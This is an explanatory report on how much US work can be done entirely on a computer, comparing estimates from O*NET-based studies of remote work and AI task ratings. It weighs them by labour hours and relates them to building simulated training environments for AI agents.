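# How much of the economy's work is done on computers and could be simulated in software

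## What is being measured and with what data

The digital share of an economy is the fraction of its work that can be done entirely through a computer. The worker receives and sends text, data, voice or video, and nobody has to touch or move anything beyond a keyboard and mouse. The figure interests economists who study remote work and automation, as well as companies that build artificial intelligence. These companies now train AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools) inside software copies of workplaces, and work that is already digital is usually the easiest to copy. Published estimates for the United States range from about a third of tasks to about half of working time, partly because they measure different things.

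### Reinforcement learning environments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a piece of work, an automatic grader called a verifier scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever earned a high score more likely. The model acts in an environment, which needs a starting state, a set of permitted actions, a verifier, and a way to reset for another attempt.

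*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) defines this formally for ordinary desktop programs. A training task consists of an environment in a starting state s₀, a written instruction p and a verification function V. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a screenshot, and responds with a mouse or keyboard action, and the program then shows its new state. When the agent finishes or runs out of steps, V scores the record of the attempt. The next attempt starts from s₀.

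Training depends on that last step. Common algorithms compare many attempts at the same problem and learn from the differences in score, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, heard that developers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model can't practise by posting the same invoice to a company's live ledger 128 times, so it trains on copies instead. One example is a code repository with a failing test suite, where the verifier reruns the tests. Another is a clone of Excel, where the model has to summarise revenue by region and the verifier compares the result with a reference solution. One such spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of training tasks.

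The digital share matters because digital and physical tasks require the builder to make different things. For a digital task, the builder can often install the program the worker uses and fill it with realistic records. For a physical task, someone has to write the physics. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) warn in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* that a screenshot of a real application shows its true state, while a picture of a simulated workshop can show an object that has no physical effect. The digital share is therefore a reasonable first guess at how much of the economy such environments could cover, but a poor final answer, as three ordinary jobs show.

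### Three sets of work

"Digital work" can mean any of three things: work people already do on a computer, work they could do through a computer if they changed how they worked, or work that can be simulated. Work is simulable if software can reproduce it closely enough that what an agent learns in the simulation also works in the real setting.

A bookkeeper's work posting invoices falls into all of them. The invoices arrive as files, the bookkeeper enters them in an accounting program, and someone building a simulation can set up a similar program with invented suppliers and a known correct answer for every entry.

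A teacher leading a class is harder to classify. Most of the lesson happens without a computer. Much of it could be taught by video, but whether that makes it a digital task depends on whether a video lesson is still the same work. A software simulation of the lesson would need simulated pupils who misunderstand things and interrupt one another as real pupils do, and a verifier that could tell whether they had learned anything. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, classify a mathematics teacher's problem-solving at the whiteboard as purely digital and a pottery instructor's demonstration as physical. Aggarwal and Welleck, however, treat writing on a classroom whiteboard as a job for a robot, which would have to uncap markers and hold an eraser.

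A cook filleting a fish does not use a computer and could not deliver the fillet through one, but the job could conceivably be simulated in software. Aggarwal and Welleck built 25 physical simulations with resets and verifiers, covering domains that include food service and materials that include soft tissue. In one of them, a robot has to pour a 150 mL glass of wine, and the verifier checks that the glass ends up with between 135 and 165 mL. Cutting is harder to simulate because the builder has to write physics that existing engines lack.

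So being digital may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a task to be simulable. Work in Epic, a hospital records system, is digital, but Epic requires an organisation's credentials, which an outside builder does not have. Builders can imitate a closed product (Barber and Denain describe a clone of Bloomberg's financial terminal), and the imitation is useful to the extent that it behaves like the original. Negotiating with a supplier by email has the same problem as teaching, because there is a person at the other end even though every message is text.

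The first two sets are closer to each other. Any work people now do wholly on a computer could also be done through one, so in principle the second set contains the first. This relationship is less clear in survey data, which tend to record whether a job involves a computer, rather than whether all of it is done on one. For example, a nurse who types readings into a tablet at the bedside also has to take the readings.

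### O*NET and its units

Most of the American estimates start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It has data on 923 occupations (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026) and describes the work in each with short task statements. The August 2026 release has 18,838 statements (O*NET, *Task Statements*). Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so if people in two occupations keep accounts, each occupation has its own statement for that task.

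Many task statements combine different kinds of work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give the example "Diagnose and repair heating systems", in which the diagnosis is reasoning that could happen on a computer but the repair needs hands. To separate the parts, researchers use O*NET's detailed work activities (DWAs), which are worded generally enough to recur across occupations. There are 2,087 of these activities, according to O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026). O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file has 24,087 links between tasks and activities, about 1.3 per task, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga score each linked pair separately.

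The same activity can be physical in one job and digital in another, so the activity alone is not enough to classify the work. For example, to carry out a financial transaction, a casino cashier handles cash, while an online merchant confirms an order by email.

Workers and experts also rate tasks on relevance to their job, importance, and frequency, with frequency measured on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". O*NET labels a task "core" if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its mean importance is 3.0 or higher, and labels all other rated tasks "supplemental". Some of these figures rest on few answers. For example, O*NET estimates that 83% of shuttle drivers and chauffeurs do one of their tasks daily, based on 61 respondents, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 96%. Other tasks have no ratings yet. The task statements for cardiologists that analysts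 entered in December 2025 had no respondents and no core label in the May 2026 release.

A separate part of the survey covers work context, meaning the physical and social conditions of a job. O*NET's *Work Context* file rates 57 such elements for 911 occupations. One question, listed in O*NET's *Reference Manual*, is how often the job requires e-mail; for civil engineers the answer is every day. A dataset in the ICPSR archive combines questions of this kind into two indices for 968 occupations, one for face-to-face work, from items such as physical proximity, and one for remote work, from items such as the use of e-mail and letters. These questions are rough proxies, and the answers describe whole occupations, so an index made from them gives a civil engineer's site inspection the same score as the report on it. In September 2026 O*NET announced a plan to expand the list to 81 elements,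 adding remote work, digital collaboration and screen exposure, among others.

According to *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), the survey contractor, RTI International, collects most of the answers by sampling workplaces and then sampling employees within them. O*NET supplements this with occupational experts, analysts, job postings and machine learning. Updates come in batches. The August 2026 release added new task ratings for 205 occupations and left the rest unchanged. Some entries are much older. In the May 2026 release, the sample links between tasks and activities for adult-education instructors date from March 2014, before the pandemic moved many lessons onto video.

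### Scoring the tasks

The practice of sorting tasks rather than whole jobs owes much to David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who studied the effect of computers on American work in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They classified tasks as routine or non-routine, depending on whether a programmer could write down explicit rules for them, and as cognitive or manual. They argued that computers replaced people in routine tasks and made them more productive in non-routine problem-solving. The split between digital and physical tasks derives partly from the one between cognitive and manual, but the two don't always match. Leading a class, for example, is cognitive work done in a room full of people. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga keep the cognitive side and replace the manual side with a five-step scale of how hard the task would be for a machine to carry out in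 the world. The lowest step is "purely digital", which they test by asking "Can this be done entirely on a computer?" The next three steps are sensing and moving about, handling objects at a fixed workstation, and handling them in unpredictable surroundings. The top step is work in which a five-second pause would cause failure.

Exposure, which readers often mistake for the digital share, measures whether AI could substantially cut the time a task takes, usually by half or more. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues established the common version in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Their raters labeled a task E1 if a language model alone could halve the time, E2 if the model would need added tools to do so, and E0 if neither would suffice. The main summary measure counts an E2 task as half an E1 task.

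A task can be digital without being exposed. Reviewing photographs of damaged property takes place entirely on a screen, but it counted as unexposed when the model in question could read only text. Exposure changes whenever the models do, which is much more often than a task's ability to be done through a computer changes. The two measures overlap a good deal, though. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga tried predicting the older exposure ratings from a single rule, that any physical interaction means no exposure, and it agreed with GPT-4's ratings on 81.1% of tasks. That is good agreement for such a crude rule, but the two measures still differ on nearly a fifth of tasks.

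Some studies need only classify each task as computer-compatible or not. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) wanted tasks that an agent without a body might take on, so they kept the computer-compatible ones that people do at least monthly. That left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. Dividing that number by the total number of O*NET tasks would not give the digital share, because the frequency condition also removed tasks.

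### From scores to a share of the economy

O*NET's task ratings describe work but don't measure how much of it there is, so researchers add employment and mean wages by occupation from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The two sources can be matched because O*NET's occupation codes extend the federal occupational classification, according to the *ONET Supporting Statement* (2015). The match is imperfect where O*NET splits one federal occupation into several, because researchers then have to decide how to divide the workers among them.

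Aggarwal and colleagues join the data for 894 occupations. They multiply employment by mean wage to get each occupation's wage bill, scale that up to total labour compensation, and scale again so that the occupations add up to US GDP. Both scaling factors are the same for every occupation, so they cancel in any share, and a share of "GDP" calculated this way is a share of the wage bill.

Every estimate then has the same form:

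share = Σ(wᵢ × dᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here i indexes the units (occupations, tasks or task-activity pairs), wᵢ is the weight of unit i, and dᵢ is its digital score, from 0 for wholly physical to 1 for wholly digital. Each estimate is defined by its choice of weights and scores.

Suppose an economy consisted of the three jobs above, with 10 hours of posting invoices, 60 of leading classes and 30 of filleting fish. Posting invoices scores 1 and filleting fish scores 0. If leading classes scores one half, the digital share is (10 + 30 + 0) / 100, or 40%. The share falls to 10% if leading classes scores 0 and rises to 70% if it scores 1. Keeping that score at one half but weighting the three jobs equally instead of by hours gives 50% for the same work.

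Aggarwal and colleagues' ranking of software also takes this form. They multiply each occupation's GDP by the fraction of its work that involves computers, which a language model assigns within bounds set by O*NET's computer-use scores. They then divide the result among programs. Adding up the amounts for all programs and dividing by GDP would give a digital share in the first of the three senses, work that people now do with a computer. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's test concerns the second sense.

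Hours are perhaps the most natural weight for tasks, but O*NET does not supply them. Its frequency scale records how often a worker does a task but not how long it takes, so a daily task may take five minutes or most of a shift. Weighting tasks by labour time therefore requires estimating their durations.

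## The case that about a third of work can be done remotely on a computer

The two best-known estimates of remote work don't depend on how long tasks take. One is that 37% of jobs can be done remotely, and the other is that 34% of task statements can. These figures agree less than they appear to, because when Matthew Barnett, who produced the second, applied his labels to whole occupations, only 13% to 18% of them qualified as remote.

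### Ruling out whole occupations

In the spring of 2020, economists wanted to know how many jobs could be done from home during the pandemic. Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated this in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, using two O*NET surveys from before the pandemic. One covers work context, and the other covers "generalized work activities", which are broad kinds of behaviour such as handling objects. The median occupation had about 25 respondents per question.

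Neither survey asked whether people could do the job at home, so Dingel and Neiman excluded an occupation if the survey answers showed any one of 15 conditions that would make working from home impossible.

Seven conditions come from the work context survey. An occupation fails if its average respondent uses email less than once a month, or if at least once a week they deal with violent people, are exposed to disease, or are exposed to minor burns, cuts, bites or stings. It also fails if the average respondent spends most of the time walking or running, or wearing protective equipment, or if a majority of respondents work outdoors every day.

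The other eight conditions come from the activities survey. An occupation fails if any of these is very important to it:

- general physical activity
- handling and moving objects
- controlling machines other than computers and vehicles
- operating vehicles or mechanised equipment
- inspecting equipment, structures or materials
- repairing mechanical equipment
- repairing electronic equipment
- performing for the public or working directly with it

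Every occupation therefore scores 0 or 1. Dingel and Neiman matched the scores to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2018 data on employment and wages. Occupations that scored 1 accounted for 37% of US jobs. Assuming everyone works the same hours, they also accounted for 46% of wages, because jobs that people can do at home tend to pay more. All computing jobs scored 1, as did 97% of legal jobs and 65% of office and administrative jobs, but only 5% of jobs for healthcare practitioners and none in construction did.

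Dingel and Neiman call 37% an upper bound because their conditions rule out only jobs that clearly can't be done from home, including in the total those that would just be difficult to do there. For example, they count 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. That seemed sensible when schools were teaching online, but reclassifying the teachers would lower the total by about six percentage points.

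Some of the errors go the other way. Occupations with 8.6% of jobs fail only the condition about working directly with the public, so dropping it would raise the share to about 46%. When the two authors scored occupations by hand as a check, both thought travel agents could work from home, but travel agents fail the test, while couriers pass it. The authors agreed with each other in about 85% of cases, and on average they counted slightly fewer jobs as possible from home than the survey rule did. So 37% is a reasonable central figure, but changing one debatable rule could move it anywhere from about 31% to 46%.

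The estimate is also an upper bound on how much work can be done remotely, not on how much is digital. Each score covers a whole occupation, so the total leaves out most of the hours healthcare practitioners spend on records but includes the hours lawyers spend in court.

Dingel and Neiman also applied their scores to 85 other countries. The share exceeds 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom and falls below 25% in Mexico and Turkey. These estimates assume that people in each occupation work the same way as their American counterparts, so they probably overstate the share in poorer countries. For Ghana, the method gives 14%, while a study they cite, based on a survey of local workers, found roughly 5%.

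### Labelling tasks one at a time

Barnett, in an analysis for Epoch AI, instead wanted to know what would happen to the economy if AI agents could do everything that a person can do through a computer, while robots lagged behind. He counted tasks rather than occupations because automation seldom takes over a whole occupation at once. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, label every O*NET task statement as remote-capable or not. A task is remote-capable if a person could do all of it from home with a computer and an internet connection.

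GPT-4o labelled 34% of the tasks as remote-capable. This is a share of statements, not of working time.

Barnett then looked at each occupation's most important tasks. The top five were all remote-capable in about 13% of occupations, and the top three in 18%. The top-five figure would be about 0.5% (0.34⁵) if remote-capable tasks were scattered among occupations at random, and 34% if each occupation's tasks were either all remote-capable or all not. So remote-capable tasks cluster, but many belong to occupations that also have important in-person tasks. Automating only the remote-capable tasks would change many more jobs than it could replace.

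The low figures surprised Barnett, who had expected something closer to Dingel and Neiman's 37%. He attributes the gap to the studies' different purposes. During the pandemic, people accepted remote services they would normally have thought inadequate, such as a doctor's appointment by video. A study of what work could continue in an emergency will therefore count more work as remote than a study of what an AI agent with a computer could take over.

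That is plausible, and the teachers are a good example of it, but I doubt it is the whole explanation.

Dingel and Neiman count jobs, so large occupations count for more, while Barnett's 13% counts every occupation equally. An occupation also passes Dingel and Neiman's test unless something rules it out, whereas Barnett's test requires five separate passes, and one in-person task is enough to fail an occupation.

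A single wrong label can also make an occupation fail the top-five test, and Barnett checked the labels only lightly. He read a small random sample, thought the labels seemed accurate, and gave no error rate. If GPT-4o recognised 95% of remote-capable tasks and its mistakes were independent, an occupation made up entirely of such tasks would still fail about 23% of the time. The 13% may therefore be somewhat too low. The 34% is less affected because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

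### Two indices from the Federal Reserve

Both estimates describe a single point in time. *The Ability to Work Remotely* (Langemeier and Tito, 2021) examined whether the potential for remote work had changed over time. It applied two definitions of that potential to O*NET questionnaires from July 2003 to February 2020, then matched the results to the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households.

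Their first index, "no physical presence", uses Dingel and Neiman's conditions. The second, "remote communications", follows a 2020 paper by Laura Montenovo and colleagues. It counts an occupation as remote if email, phone calls and memos are very important in it, whatever its physical demands.

The two indices moved very differently. According to the data that the Federal Reserve published with the study, the share of workers in occupations needing no physical presence rose from 35% to 42%. The share in occupations with heavy remote communication rose from less than 10% to almost 50%. (The first index ends at 42% rather than 37% because Dingel and Neiman used a different source for employment.)

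The physical demands of American work changed fairly little in 17 years, but the way people communicated at work changed a great deal. This is somewhat reassuring about the estimates of about a third, since they depend mainly on physical demands. It also suggests that the second index mostly measures how far offices had adopted email. Tito (2025), in *Decoding the Productivity Puzzle*, finds that this index correlates strongly with computer ownership and internet use, and that it has risen about five more percentage points since before the pandemic.

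Just before the pandemic, both indices were much closer to the share of people who could work remotely if they had to than to the share who did. In 2004 the remote communications index stood at 16.5%, close to the 15% of employment that a supplement to the household survey found was actually remote. By early 2020 the index had roughly tripled, while Langemeier and Tito report that the share of people working from home had stayed remarkably stable. When the pandemic arrived, between 35% and 45% of workers switched to remote work.

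### What people do now

Most of the work done remotely during the pandemic has since moved back to workplaces. In March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked* (2026), 35.7 million of the 157.8 million people at work did some paid work at home. Their hours at home made up 15.5% of all hours worked.

Other surveys give higher numbers. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, put the share of full paid days worked from home at about 26% in July 2026. Over the preceding year, 12% of full-time employees were fully remote, 26% split their time and 62% were always on site. Their survey is online, and they acknowledge that it may over-represent people comfortable with technology. Decker (2026), in *How Many People Work From Home?*, argues that estimates of this size are too high, partly because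 surveys by phone or in person find less remote work. Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, in *Measuring Work from Home*, attribute most of the disagreement to definitions, and say it shrinks greatly once the surveys ask about the same thing and the same people. Even 26% is well below the estimates that a third of work can be done remotely, so the dispute hardly matters for that comparison.

The share is even lower in job advertisements. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model, trained on 30,000 human labels, to classify nearly 600 million postings from five countries. In the United States, the share of postings that offer at least one remote day a week rose from about 3.5% in 2019 to between 9% and 10% in mid-2026. Employers don't always mention remote work in advertisements, so these figures probably understate how much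 of it they allow.

In occupations that pass Dingel and Neiman's test, an average of 16% of American job postings in 2025 offered remote work, against 4% in occupations that fail. The test therefore has some predictive value, but there are large exceptions. Travel agents fail it, yet roughly a third of postings for them offer remote work, while kindergarten teachers pass and have one of the lowest shares of any occupation.

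Official data on hours show the same pattern across broader groups:

| Occupation group | Jobs that can be done at home (Dingel and Neiman) | Hours worked at home in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 100% | 49.3% |
| Education, training and library | 98% | 7.6% |
| Legal | 97% | 31.8% |
| Business and financial operations | 88% | 39.8% |
| Office and administrative support | 65% | 18.9% |
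| Healthcare practitioners | 5% | 7.6% |
| Healthcare support | 2% | 9.3% |
| Food preparation and serving | 0% | 0.9% |

The amount of digital work can exceed the amount actually done remotely, because a programmer who drives to an office does the same work there as at home. Where people work depends heavily on what their employer wants. In 2022, Boeing and Lockheed Martin each offered remote work in about half of their advertisements for managers. By 2025, Hansen and colleagues found, Lockheed Martin offered it in nearly all of them and Boeing in about 10%. Changes in how much of the managers' work could be done on a computer are unlikely to explain that gap.

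Nestoriak and Oh (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *What Makes Work from Home Work?*, using a government survey of employers. They find that physical tasks make telework less likely, but that even in occupations where telework is common, only about two thirds of jobs offer it. Barrero and colleagues find that employees would like to work from home about half a day more each week than they do.

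The amount of remote work isn't a lower bound on computer work either, because people can work at home without using a computer. A childminder who looks after children in the childminder's own home could do almost none of that work on a computer. The official figures count all paid work at home, and childcare workers also meet Dingel and Neiman's conditions for jobs that can be done at home. These hours are probably too few to change the national total much, but they can matter within an occupation. In healthcare support, for example, the hours worked at home may include care given in the worker's own home as well as paperwork and video calls.

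The 2024–25 figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* almost exactly matches Dingel and Neiman's 37%. But being able to work at home is a weaker condition than being able to do the whole job there, so the match may be partly luck.

### What a third of the work would be worth

The size of the remote share limits how much the economy could gain from automating remote work alone. Barnett models output with a standard production function, Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where R is remote labour, N is non-remote labour, α is the weight on remote labour and A is technology. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. In his pessimistic case σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. With α set to 0.34 and both kinds of labour measured relative to today's amounts, output relative to today's is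 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). If AI makes remote labour unlimited, 0.34/R falls to zero and output becomes N/0.66. Barnett also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move into non-remote work, which raises the non-remote workforce from 66 to 83 out of every 100 workers. Output therefore rises to (83/66)/0.66, or about 1.9 times today's level. If nobody moved, it would rise to about 1.5 times. If the remote share were 50% instead of 34%, and half of the displaced workers still moved, output would rise to 3 times today's level.

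Barnett thinks an elasticity of 0.5 is much too low. He took it from research on food and other goods, as an extreme case of two things that are poor substitutes for each other. He prefers a higher number for two reasons.

His first reason comes from the pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers moved to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and some of that fall came from people who stopped working. If remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work, he argues, GDP should have fallen far more. Fitting the model to these data gives an elasticity of 12.9, which he says to take with "a huge grain of salt".

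His second reason comes from research on skilled and unskilled labour, which he uses as a stand-in for remote and non-remote labour. A review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour found that most lay between 1 and 3, and that the true value was probably nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. In his optimistic case, where the elasticity is 10, output grows more than tenfold if remote labour increases by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

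One objection is that physical work would become the bottleneck. Even an unlimited supply of architects can't build houses without builders, and in the model any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, however many AI workers there are. Dingel and Neiman similarly warn that their share of jobs doesn't translate directly into a share of output, because jobs that people can do at home and jobs that they can't probably depend on each other.

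The pandemic is weak evidence against this objection. Most people who went home in 2020 kept doing the same work there, while nurses and warehouse workers kept working in person. That shows that much office work can move, but not that more office work can make up for fewer nurses. Barnett acknowledges that GDP may have held up because a large share of tasks could be done remotely all along, rather than because remote work substitutes well for other work. He replies that the gains from automation would still be large, since there would be more work to automate. This is a fair reply, but it would mean that his 34% is too low, and it leaves the elasticity of substitution unknown.

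The comparison with skilled labour has a similar problem, because skilled work is often physical. Surgeons and nurses are highly trained, but hardly any healthcare practitioners pass Dingel and Neiman's test. The choice of elasticity still makes a large difference to projected output. If remote labour grew a hundredfold and Barnett's other assumptions held, output would be about 1.9 times today's with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 5.6 times with an elasticity of 1.

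## The case that about half of working time is digital

Barnett's 34% is a share of task statements, regardless of how long people spend on each. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga try to count hours instead, and estimate that 48.9% of American labour time goes on work that people could do entirely on a computer. The estimate is part of a larger classification, in which language models rated each piece of work for cognitive complexity, physical difficulty and regulation.

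### Five levels of physical difficulty

The physical scale runs from D0 to D4, based on the sensing, movement or handling the work inherently requires. Each level has a boundary test.

| Level | What the work requires | Boundary test | Share of labour time |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0, purely digital | Only text, data, code, voice or video, in and out | Can someone do it entirely on a computer? | 48.9% |
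| D1, sensing or moving about | Perceiving a physical place or moving through it | Does it involve perceiving or moving, but no touching of specific objects? | 14.8% |
| D2, handling in engineered spaces | Repeatable contact with objects, as at a fixed workstation | Could someone fully engineer the workspace? | 16.2% |
| D3, handling in unpredictable spaces | Contact with objects that vary, deform or turn up in new arrangements | Could the worker pause for five seconds without consequence? | 19.5% |
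| D4, real-time coordination | Perceiving, moving and handling all at once, under time pressure | Would a five-second pause cause failure? | 0.6% |

Drafting a legal brief is D0, and planning the layout of a building's pipes is D1. A paralegal's work updating a law library's printed volumes is D2. Sorting recycling by hand is D3, and so is picking strawberries, because every berry has a different shape. Both jobs are rated D3 even though they need little training, because the scale measures how hard the work would be for a machine.

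The digital share depends most on the boundary between D0 and D1, which can move. Reviewing photographs of damaged property is D0, while inspecting the damage in person would be D1, although the judgement involved may be the same. One of the two authors describes repairing household plumbing by sending photographs to an AI model, which diagnosed the fault while the author did the physical work. Some D1 work could therefore become digital if a person or a fixed camera supplied the pictures.

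The boundaries between the higher levels are less convincing. A lorry driver who stopped responding for five seconds on a motorway would probably crash, which sounds like D4, but Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga put driving that needs a commercial licence at D3, along with robotaxis. Moving commercial driving to D4 would noticeably enlarge that level but leave the digital share unchanged.

The cognitive scale, C0 to C4, is based on imagining an instruction manual for the work. C0 work needs no manual, and a manual for C1 work could give the whole procedure. For C2 work it could only offer guidelines, because two workers might produce different but equally good results. C3 work needs a specialist, and C4 work produces methods that other people will use. The regulatory scale, R0 to R4, classifies work by what restricts it. No rule restricts R0 work. The restrictions come from customers' expectations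 at R1, professional standards at R2 and statutes at R3. R4 covers acts that only a person can perform, such as giving sworn testimony.

### How the models rated the work

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga used three mid-priced language models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) to rate 23,850 task-activity pairs. Because the models rated pairs rather than whole tasks, a task with both digital and physical parts can count as partly digital.

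Every model received the same rubric of about 5,200 words, with definitions, boundary tests and worked examples. For each occupation, it also received a description of the job, its working conditions, the abilities it requires, its licensing status and the list of pairs to rate. This context can change a rating considerably. For a kindergarten teacher, for example, "operate equipment" means using classroom technology, not heavy machinery.

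The models had to write out their reasoning on each scale before choosing a level. The rubric also included a warning not to rate work as difficult just because the person doing it has a prestigious job. For example, a surgeon who dictates notes after an operation is only reporting from memory, however hard the operation was.

If the three models disagreed on any scale, the pair went to a second round. Each model received the reasoning from all three, with the models' names removed, and rated the pair again. The final label was the level that at least two models chose. The paper's two descriptions of the second round differ on whether the models also received the original labels. This matters a little, because a model shown the others' labels may copy them.

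By the end, 98.5% of pairs had a majority label on all three scales, but this only requires two of the three models to agree after reading one another's arguments. A better test is whether the whole procedure gives the same answer twice. It was run three times on 420 calibration tasks from 12 occupations, chosen to cover the full range of ratings. On the physical scale, two runs agreed on 79.5% of ratings before the second round and 88.6% after it.

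Roughly one rating in nine changes when the procedure runs again. Removing the randomness from the models' answers made no measurable difference, which suggests that most of these cases are borderline. The changes probably have little effect on the 48.9% digital share, because moves between D2 and D3 don't alter it and moves into and out of D0 partly cancel out.

Errors that all three models share would be more serious, because repeating the procedure can't reveal them. The authors also tried larger models from the same three companies, and these chose D3 or D4 more often. The authors kept the smaller models' ratings because they thought the larger models' ratings reflected what robots can do today instead of what the task requires. They may well be right, but they had no human ratings on the physical scale that could have settled the question.

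### From ratings to hours

To turn the ratings into a share of labour time, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga multiply the number of people in each occupation by the fraction of their time that each task takes. If an occupation employs 100,000 people and a task takes 20% of their time, the task counts as the work of 20,000 full-time workers.

The time fractions are hard to estimate because O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take. The paper estimates them from O*NET's ratings of frequency, importance and relevance, using a method that the UK's Office for National Statistics calibrated in 2022. If workers tend to fit many short digital tasks between longer physical ones, as a nurse does when entering readings between patients, the method could overestimate the time spent on digital tasks. Because the 48.9% is based on survey ratings rather than recorded hours, it isn't accurate to a tenth of a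 percentage point.

When work is classified on both the physical and cognitive scales, the largest category is digital work that calls for judgement in context (C2 and D0), which makes up 27.9% of all labour time and 57% of digital labour time. Digital work that follows a set procedure (C1) makes up another 15.3% of all labour time, and digital work that needs a specialist makes up 4.0%.

By contrast, in work that involves handling things (D2 and above), about four fifths of the time goes on tasks that are self-evident or follow a procedure. Training environments for much of this physical work would have goals that are easy to state but movements that are hard to simulate. Most digital work has no movement to simulate, but a task may have several good answers, so a verifier can't always compare the result with one reference solution.

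The estimate also depends on how up to date O*NET is, because the models rated tasks as they are worded there. The task list for photographers still includes developing film with chemicals, which counts as D2 although photographers now do the equivalent work on a computer. One task for graphic designers still involves pasting up layouts for the printer. For paralegals, filing documents with court clerks counts as D3, even though many courts now require electronic filing. Old descriptions like these make the digital share too low. They probably have only a modest effect on the national total, because these occupations are fairly small and the descriptions of plumbers' work, for example, are still largely accurate.

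### Why the narrower figure is 40.2%

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give more prominence to a smaller number, 40.2%, which leaves out some digital work for other reasons and so is not a more cautious estimate of the digital share. Excluding work that needs a specialist or produces new methods (C3 and C4) lowers the 48.9% digital share to 44.7%. Excluding work restricted by professional standards, by statute or by the need for a human being (R2 and above) leaves 40.2%.

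These exclusions make sense in a paper about where AI could save a worker at least half the time on a task without running into a professional or legal barrier. They are less useful for measuring how much work is digital. Writing a legal brief is a C3 task, and a lawyer does it on a computer whether or not a language model could do it well.

The cognitive limit also reflects a March 2026 judgement about what models could do, and even at the time the paper called the exclusion of C3 debatable. The 48.9% doesn't depend on that judgement, so it should go out of date more slowly. Excluding specialist work could also be counterproductive for a company training AI agents, since that may be the work it most wants its models to practise.

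The regulatory exclusion is small partly because a rule counts as a barrier only if it would stop a licensed professional from using AI to help. A law that reserves diagnosis for doctors, for example, doesn't necessarily prevent a doctor from reading a scan with the help of AI, because the doctor still makes the diagnosis. Far more work would be excluded if the test were whether AI could replace the doctor. 19.6% of all labour time falls at R2 or above, but much of that is physical or already excluded as specialist work, so the final step removes only 4.5 percentage points.

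The regulatory ratings also show that repeatable results aren't necessarily correct. After the second round, separate runs agreed on 98.3% of these ratings, the highest agreement on any scale. Yet for the same 18 licensed occupations, individual models' estimates of the share of tasks that regulation really restricts ranged from 11% to 44%. Discussion between the models had produced a consistent answer even though they started far apart. The 88.6% on the physical scale deserves some caution for the same reason.

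### The physical split in earlier exposure ratings

One way to check the physical scale is to compare it with ratings that other people made for a different purpose, such as Eloundou and colleagues' exposure labels. They labeled unexposed tasks E0 and exposed tasks E1 or E2, and they defined these labels without mentioning hands or objects.

The labels still come close to separating physical work from other work, because the raters were told to imagine a model that could read and write only text and take in about 2,000 words at a time. Such a model could not see a boiler or turn a valve, so the raters were bound to label most work of that kind as unexposed.

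That is why the rule that any physical requirement means no exposure could match 81.1% of GPT-4's labels. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also tried all 64 combinations of cut-offs on their three scales, and none did better. Adding cognitive complexity and regulation to the rule did not improve the match.

Using the share of exposed tasks to estimate the digital share would tend to give too high a figure. Of the tasks that GPT-4 labelled unexposed, 90.4% have a physical requirement, but of the tasks with a physical requirement, it labelled only 73.3% unexposed. It labelled the rest exposed, meaning that a text model could speed them up, perhaps because the model could help with the thinking while a person did the handling. These two percentages imply that physical tasks labelled exposed account for about three quarters of the rule's errors.

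The same three percentages imply that about 45% of the tasks in the comparison were purely digital, counting every task equally. That is much closer to the 48.9% of labour time than to Barnett's 34% of tasks. So measuring hours instead of tasks probably explains only a small part of the difference between a third and a half. More of it must come from what the raters counted as digital.

One of those choices concerns physical presence. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga originally planned a separate scale for how much of a task's time requires the worker to be there in person. A pilot with 1,689 tasks showed that presence clearly mattered to the earlier ratings: 63.6% of unexposed tasks scored in the top two levels of the scale, compared with 14.1% of E1 tasks and 18.4% of E2 tasks.

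They dropped the scale because it combined two different reasons a worker might have to be present. A janitor has to be in the building because the floor is there, while a priest has to be at the Eucharist because the rite requires one. They moved the first reason to the physical scale and the second to the regulatory scale. As a result, work that people normally do face to face can count as purely digital if it involves no sensing or handling, which is a generous rule for jobs such as teaching.

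Other measures of what AI can do also put physical jobs at the bottom. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had language models score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on features such as how much people differ in their ability to do them and how much training data exists. Maintenance, agriculture and construction had the lowest exposure. The results correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, who used a completely different prompt.

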